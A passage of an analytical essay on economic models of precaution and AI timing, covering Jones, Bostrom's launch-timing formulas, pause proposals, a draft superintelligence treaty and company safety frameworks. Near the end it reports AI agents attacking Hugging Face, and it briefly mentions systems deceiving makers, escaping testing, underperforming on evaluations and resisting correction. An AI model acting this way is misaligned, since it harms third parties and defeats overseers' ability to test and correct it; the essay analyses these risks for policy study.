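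The value of waiting is easy to define but hard to measure. The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than more conventional questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, researchers surveyed 158 people about paying for cleaner water. They estimated that the cost of committing now, without another year to learn more, was over 75% of what people would pay on average.

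At Clear Lake the value of waiting counted against the environmental measure. This can happen whenever a precaution is itself hard to reverse. A government that replaces its power stations to limit climate change can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, but the damage to the climate from waiting can't be undone either. Quasi-option value therefore doesn't always favour caution. Anyone who uses it to argue for an AI moratorium has to show that lifting the moratorium would be easier than withdrawing the technology.

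### When learning calls for more restraint today

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that today's choice affects later welfare only by removing options. According to *Option Value and Flexibility*, the economist Larry Epstein emphasised this limitation in 1980 and developed a more general model. In many real cases the hazard accumulates. People who emit carbon dioxide or breathe asbestos dust add to a danger they will face later, even if they keep every option open.

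In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled people who consume a substance in two periods and suffer damage that depends on their total consumption. Between the two periods, scientists report on how toxic the substance is. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that face the same risk at the start, but one expects better research. They took Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration to mean that this society should be at least as careful today as the other.

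Better research has two opposing effects on how much people consume today. It lets them fit their later consumption to the facts, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to go without now. But it also makes the future more variable, because their later consumption depends on what the scientists report. People who respond to a riskier future by building up a reserve will consume less of the substance today. Economists call this tendency prudence, as distinct from risk aversion, which is a dislike of the risk itself.

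Which effect wins depends on the satisfaction *v* that people get from consumption. Absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, where the primes mark the first, second and third derivatives. Better research calls for more restraint today if

*P* ≥ 2*A*

The condition requires prudence to be at least twice as strong as risk aversion. It decides the question when the risk is small, when the damage can take only two levels, or when *v* belongs to a standard family of functions. There is no general rule for other cases.

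A common choice for *v* has one parameter, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar, and when *γ* is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. For this function *A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ*+1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so the condition holds only if *γ* is 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100, and macroeconomists mostly use values of 1 or more. On most of this range, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of a possibly harmful substance today, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of precaution would expect.

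Irreversibility changes the result, because people who can't remove what has accumulated have a further reason to consume less now. In one numerical example, research revises the probability of severe damage from 50% to either 70% or 30%. With *γ* at 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts present consumption from 10 to 4 if people can remove the substance later, and to below 2 if they can't. With *γ* at 2, the two effects conflict, so better research can either lower or raise consumption today.

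In this model, knowledge comes from scientists, and they learn at the same rate however much of the substance people consume. That assumption is reasonable for laboratory toxicology but less so for harms that appear only after years of widespread use.

### Weitzman's fat tails

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites the economist Martin Weitzman, and Gollier and colleagues, in support of aggressive precaution under deep uncertainty about catastrophe. That is a fair reading of Weitzman's result, but Gollier's is too conditional to support it.

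Weitzman argued in 2009 that standard cost-benefit analysis can break down when a disaster has fat tails, meaning that probability falls slowly as the harm grows. Suppose the probability halves each time the possible harm doubles, so that a harm of 1 has a probability of one half, a harm of 2 one quarter, and a harm of 4 one eighth. Each step adds 0.5 to the expected harm, so the total has no limit. If the probability fell to a quarter of its previous value at each step, the total would be finite and the extremes would hardly matter. Weitzman thought climate change was more like the first case, because scientists have too few observations to rule out extreme warming and people would suffer enormously if their consumption fell close to zero. Society would then pay almost anything to reduce the danger. Learning helps only slowly in his argument, because observations of ordinary conditions reveal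 little about extreme ones.

William Nordhaus, the economist who built the best-known cost-benefit model of climate change, objected that this result requires the extreme assumption that the loss becomes infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. People don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept small fatal risks for modest benefits. If the worst loss is finite, however large, the expected harm is finite too, and the probability of that loss matters again. Nordhaus is right about this, but the result of a cost-benefit analysis may still depend mostly on the probability of the worst cases, which is the number analysts know least about.

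### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the waiting-to-learn idea to technologies such as generative AI. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows more productive every year. The new technology may have harmful uses that are not yet known. If these lead to a disaster, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it is clear that they harm learning.

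A sector should switch when its immediate gain is greater than *μληL*. Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and *L* is what it would lose by being stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors switch.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20%. They chose double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. If there is a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 4% a year.

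If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, it should take about 40 years to reach the whole economy. If it grows 1.8 points faster, it should take almost 60. The more promising technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do also grows faster, and because so much of its benefit lies in the distant future that a short delay loses relatively little of it. Under the formula, the first sectors still adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years, compared with about eighteen for the slower one, so the extra caution applies mainly to the most dangerous uses. It disappears in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

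These long delays depend heavily on how society learns. With these numbers, *μ* falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it falls at this speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for disinformation, which a few users can demonstrate. But taken literally, the assumption implies that 40 years without a disaster would be just as reassuring if nobody had used the technology.

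Gans (2024) focuses on this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, the argument often favours faster adoption, because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is strongest where people can reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that people might learn something from trying the technology in a few sectors, but leave the question to future research. Gans's assumption seems the better one for a faulty tutoring program, but discovering a harm early through use is worthless if nobody survives it.

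Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a tax that varies by sector. Another is a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage can adopt when they choose, while more dangerous ones have to wait until a set date. Both remedies require regulators to know roughly where the damage would be greatest.

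In the model, a disaster is costly, but the economy carries on afterwards. The technology's growth rate must also stay below the 4% discount rate, or the benefits become infinite. We can therefore learn little from the model about either extinction or the explosive growth that some people expect from superintelligence.

### Growth against extinction

In the simpler model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and if people survive, they keep the higher living standards.

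The calculation values a year of life at about $250,000, based on Americans' willingness to pay for safety. That is roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that a year of AI adds. A 2% chance is as bad as losing 12%, so society shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures, and the small difference between them reverses the answer.

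At a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long this takes depends on *γ*, which also determines Gollier's result. With *γ* at 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, raises consumption about 55-fold and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. The richer people are, the less they gain from extra consumption and the more they lose by dying. Jones adds that poor people, for whom extra income is worth more, might reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse.

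His second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. He also lets AI cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking. A singularity here means immediate infinite consumption.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
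|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that they are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern whether people live or die. An argument for building AI based on his model therefore depends mainly on medical progress and little on economic growth.

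Jones finds that if society hardly discounts the future and AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, even with *γ* at 3. This result is hard to accept. It follows from adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, including the extra people alive at any time because lives are longer. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see the two differently and might want stricter limits.

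A high value of *γ* makes Jones's society refuse most gambles with extinction, but it makes Gollier's less willing to hold back today in anticipation of better research. These results are compatible because Jones asks how much risk is worth taking, while Gollier asks whether the prospect of learning should change what people do now. Assuming strong risk aversion therefore doesn't strengthen every economic argument for precaution.

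In Jones's model, society knows the risk from the start, learns nothing more, and chooses between AI now and no AI ever. He concedes that delay may be optimal while the risk can still be lowered. If we add a ten-year delay to his equations, the best choice depends on how much safety research lowers the risk in that time. With *γ* at 2, AI that brings 10% growth and halves mortality, and a 20% risk of extinction, using AI now is better than never using it, because the risk is below the 29% limit. But waiting is better than either if the research would bring the risk below about 17%. If the research would achieve nothing, waiting is slightly worse than going ahead, because people lose a decade of faster growth and longer lives. Bostrom has since built a timing model around losses of this kind. The ten-year calculation assumes that nobody else builds the AI in the meantime, and Tan argues that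 a race reduces the value of waiting.

A post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, applies Jones's model to pauses. Its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results on pauses, and that a pause is worthwhile in some cases once the error is corrected. Tan describes a 2025 paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which people discount the future more heavily as the risk of extinction rises, and invest less in reducing that risk.

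In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what the United States effectively spent during the Covid-19 pandemic. His earlier figures already imply a large sum. He valued the life of a typical 40-year-old American at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth around $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of average consumption. At that price, safety research would be worth paying for even if it removed only a little risk.

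## The case for building advanced AI without long delay

In Jones's model, people should accept a much larger risk of extinction for longer lives than for greater wealth. The case for building advanced AI soon depends heavily on the prospect of longer lives. Its supporters argue that delay also causes deaths, because people die of diseases that a more capable system might have cured. Some supporters think the danger from AI is small. Nick Bostrom, who did much to publicise the danger in *Superintelligence*, thinks that it may be large, but that people alive today could still expect to live longer if developers launched superintelligence fairly soon.

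### The proactionary principle

Max More is a transhumanist philosopher, meaning that he favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. In 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. It treats people's freedom to innovate as highly valuable to humanity. Under the principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, count the opportunities lost as well as the direct costs of the restriction, and keep the restriction proportionate to the size and probability of the harm. More pointed out that few people understood the most useful inventions when they were new.

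Much of this agrees with the European Commission's guidance, which also recommends proportionate measures and examining costs. The main difference is that More puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. That is a sensible default for products whose failures are small and easy to notice, but it works badly if the first failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, because nobody could prove the harm in time to prevent it.

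In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called the precautionary principle deeply immoral and claimed that its inventors had wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. He also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called those deaths "a form of murder". His history is wrong, since German lawmakers first took up precaution because of damaged forests and polluted seas. The accusation of murder also assumes that AI would save more people than it killed, which the two sides disagree about.

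An opinion piece in the online magazine Persuasion opposes a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence and argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. It also argues that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and that a system which improves itself will eventually stop improving, as nearly all processes do. Improvement must level off somewhere, but there is no obvious reason for it to do so near the human level.

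### Surgery or Russian roulette

Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and will probably be dead within months. The operation could kill him immediately, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Bostrom does not assume that the danger from superintelligence is small.

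A person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient who declines the surgery is not. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine changes enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who might exist in future count too, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of eight billion people. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

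### A break-even risk of 97%

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and if that rate never rose with age, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

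(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

When critics objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that he had not meant the simple model to show that such a risk was acceptable, and that his later models take account of other factors. One reader raised a more basic objection. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 97% of people, which most people would call mass murder, would be worthwhile if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years instead of 40.

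Bostrom answered that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That explains why the certain deaths of 97% of people seem worse than a gamble in which everyone has the same chance of dying. But the gamble is worse in one way, because it may leave nobody to rebuild, whereas the 3% who survive the massacre could have children.

### How long to wait

Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, a constant share of people, *m*₀ = 1/40, die each year before the launch, and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 die each year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

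*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the formula gives a negative wait, they should launch at once. The formula is based on the idea that people should wait as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than the share of lives lost to the delay. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The next year of research then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people will die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also about 2% of people. Because the two nearly balance, the best wait is only eight months.

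The table gives some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The columns show the risk of an immediate launch.

| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
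| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4 years come from the formula. The published table has 14.3 years there, apparently copied from the neighbouring cell.

The longest waits occur when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research is fast, the danger is soon gone, and if it achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait. The formula also implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level, wherever it started, and that this level is higher when research is slower. The level is about 3% if research halves the risk each year, 19% if it cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 69% if it cuts the risk by 1% a year.

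These short waits depend on a death rate that is too high. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but in his model 2.5% die each year. He chose that rate so that people would have 40 years left on average. Most of them will actually die late in that period, when they are old, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress would be about eleven years instead of eight months. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than eleven years but still much longer than eight months.

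### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time, starting with a discount rate of 3% a year for people who simply care less about what happens to them later. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18, so superintelligence multiplies the value of a life by less than two instead of by 35.

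Second, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. In Bostrom's main example, each year of that life is twice as good, which favours an earlier launch. But even an unlimited improvement would not always justify launching immediately, because people would still want the best chance of living to enjoy it.

The third is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom takes his main figure for this attitude from studies in health economics, but it seems rather low, since it implies that a person would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double the value of their remaining years.

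The next table adds these assumptions in turn. The break-even risks follow from Bostrom's formulas, and the waits are from his tables.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait at 20% risk, cut by 10% a year | Wait at 50% risk, cut by 10% a year | Wait at 50% risk, cut by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
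| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| And diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that the adjustments don't overturn the basic result, and most of the waits do remain fairly short. But the waits in the last column go from zero to 29 years and back, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. He has advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

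### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably can't. People who are poor or in constant pain have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits to the badly off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch than the dates in his tables.

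This depends on whom one counts as badly off. A person of 85 has little time left but has already had a long life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer is no great gain. The young would then have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how much risk they may impose on the young.

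### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic timing model assumes that safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first three or four months and 25% for the next year. After that, progress slows as researchers run out of easy improvements.

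Suppose such a system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until the system exists. If developers can't build it sooner, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to pause for 1.3 years before launch, by which time the risk is about 20%. If they can, the best choice is to build it as soon as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes five years earlier, with a risk of about 26%.

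Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan then becomes a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The gain is a form of quasi-option value, and Bostrom stresses that it depends on whether decision-makers will act on the results.

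The case for reaching the testing stage quickly is weaker than the case for pausing there before launch. It relies on a burst of safety progress, whose speed Bostrom assumed, and on a model in which all the danger comes at launch. If a system could escape or deceive its makers during testing, reaching that stage sooner would also bring some of the danger sooner.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Developers may move to less careful countries or work in secret. A pause with an exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less public scrutiny. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be dangerously sudden when it ends. The pause may also never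 end, or governments may enforce it with a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. No government has to enforce such a pause, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A moratorium imposed by one government, or an international ban, could last longer but carries more of the dangers on his list. He is also somewhat open to a short-term agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

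These are reasonable warnings, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and some apply to racing as well. Armed forces, for example, will take an interest in superintelligence whether or not anyone pauses. The pause he recommends often lasts a year or more, but he thinks any developer's present lead is only a few months. In a close race, a late pause would therefore need the government action or international agreement that he worries about, when competitors had the most to gain by refusing.

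### Whether superintelligence would deliver the benefits

In Bostrom's main models, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone alive a much longer life. But people might survive the launch without gaining 1,400 years, because ageing proves harder to treat than he hopes or because only the rich get the treatment. This possibility matters more when the future is discounted. At a discount rate of 3%, and with no improvement in the quality of life, the break-even risk falls from 44% to about 7% if a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing the very long lives and otherwise changes nothing.

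Several readers objected that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, a small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models omit such outcomes, and including them would lower the level of risk worth taking.

Longer lives may also come from ordinary medicine or specialised AI. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so readers can't tell how much it should lengthen the waits in his main tables. He does suggest that AI short of superintelligence might produce the breakthrough, which favours a rule that stops only the work on superintelligence.

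### Patients who have not agreed to the operation

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and says he would ask for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's own analysis makes the omission more serious, because he shows that people's interests conflict. A launch date chosen to suit the old and ill would expose the young to a danger they could have avoided by waiting.

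Häggström also objects that Bostrom's calculations measure people's well-being and mostly ignore their preferences. He expects that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey on this question, and a person with terminal cancer might answer differently. Häggström calls it a kind of paternalism to launch advanced AI on the basis of Bostrom's calculations regardless of what people say they want.

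Bostrom discusses one preference at length, people's concern for their families. A grandmother may want advanced AI launched later for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want it launched earlier for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This argument leaves out people who care whether humanity continues after everyone they know has died.

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as the mere result of a calculation. Bostrom has told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that philosophers are right to work out what such a part implies. That is a good defence of the research but a less convincing one of the paper's abstract, whose opening sentence makes the surgery comparison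 unconditionally.

### People who do not yet exist

Bostrom's earlier work pointed in nearly the opposite direction. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's future. Bostrom also cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they lower this risk.

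The future could be extremely long. If humanity could survive for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only a millionth of one percent of that time. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

Even on this view, humanity should not wait forever, because something else might destroy it in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve the chance of a successful launch by no more than the yearly risk from other catastrophes. Suppose those catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity should then wait about 29 years and launch when the risk is just under 1%. With the same AI risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's basic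 model gives a wait of eight months and a risk at launch of nearly 19%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more risk.

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. In exchanges with critics, Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, since governments spend far more on today's population than on preventing distant disasters. But his critics pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

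Even a modest concern for future people changes the results considerably. One reader adapted Bostrom's basic model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans do best to wait about nine years, when the risk is 32%. People willing to make the sacrifice can wait about 22 years, which lowers the risk to 16%.

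## What precautionary proposals and rules for AI require

Bostrom's formulas give a launch date only if we know how fast safety research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that for a system that doesn't exist yet. Rules drafted for AI mostly set conditions instead of dates. They have the same parts as the older precautionary texts and differ most over whether work should stop or continue while the evidence is unclear.

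### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The best-known early proposal was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said developers and outside experts should use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

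The letter's pause could end after six months regardless of what anyone had learned. But the signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This is a strong precautionary rule with no time limit, so it fits badly with a six-month pause. The letter's reasonable-doubt standard comes from criminal trials, where prosecutors have to meet it. Developers would probably have needed much longer than six months to meet it, because they could not explain how their systems reached their answers.

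The institute left out the time limit in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could keep it safe and under control, and when the public strongly supported going ahead. It lists dangers ranging from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction. It does not define consensus or name anyone to decide when it has been reached.

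In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, calls for Britain to lead negotiations on one. He points out that 98% of nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is some evidence that governments can agree on a prohibition, but we can't learn anything from the convention about ending one, because its drafters meant it to last indefinitely.

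### A draft treaty

The Statement's demand is one sentence long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out what such a prohibition could involve. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops everyone from advancing AI toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The coalition would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations):

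- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the training.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model freely.

The draft's limit on training computation is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

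A limit on computation alone would be of little use within a few years, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after just over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general AI models more capable or would undermine the inspections. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that developers use only approved training methods. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

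They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, but a reader can reject that belief and still accept the draft. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since societies already take strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for instance in nuclear power. They want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

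### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies' own rules normally let development continue but require more protection as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and Critical capability if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

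OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The requirement that a danger be measurable is odd for a precautionary rule, since the precautionary principle is mainly for dangers that nobody can measure well. In 2025 OpenAI tracked abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It left long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests for further study because they did not yet meet its criteria, though a system that resisted correction in the way Bostrom described would probably need both abilities.

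OpenAI applied its Critical threshold in August 2026. In July its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that a new model called Astra might have Critical abilities in cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It also extended its monitoring rules to all of Astra's work with tools after deciding that the model *may* be Critical. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, which was more cautious than the rule's wording required.

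Anthropic's policy binds the company less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the 2026 version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Under the policy, Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, maintains a roadmap of safety work, and lets its chief executive and board, among others, veto big advances in capability. Anthropic also lists the rules it would like every company to follow, but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

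### Safety cases before training continues

Under a threshold rule, someone first has to detect a dangerous ability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, so it puts the burden on the developer from the start. Companies in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as concerning whether a system is safe to deploy.

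OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes moving this argument to an earlier stage. Developers would have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, meaning training in which one of the most capable models attempts tasks and receives scores for its results. The proposal stops short of requiring full safety cases, which OpenAI treats as something to work towards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines leave out deployment.

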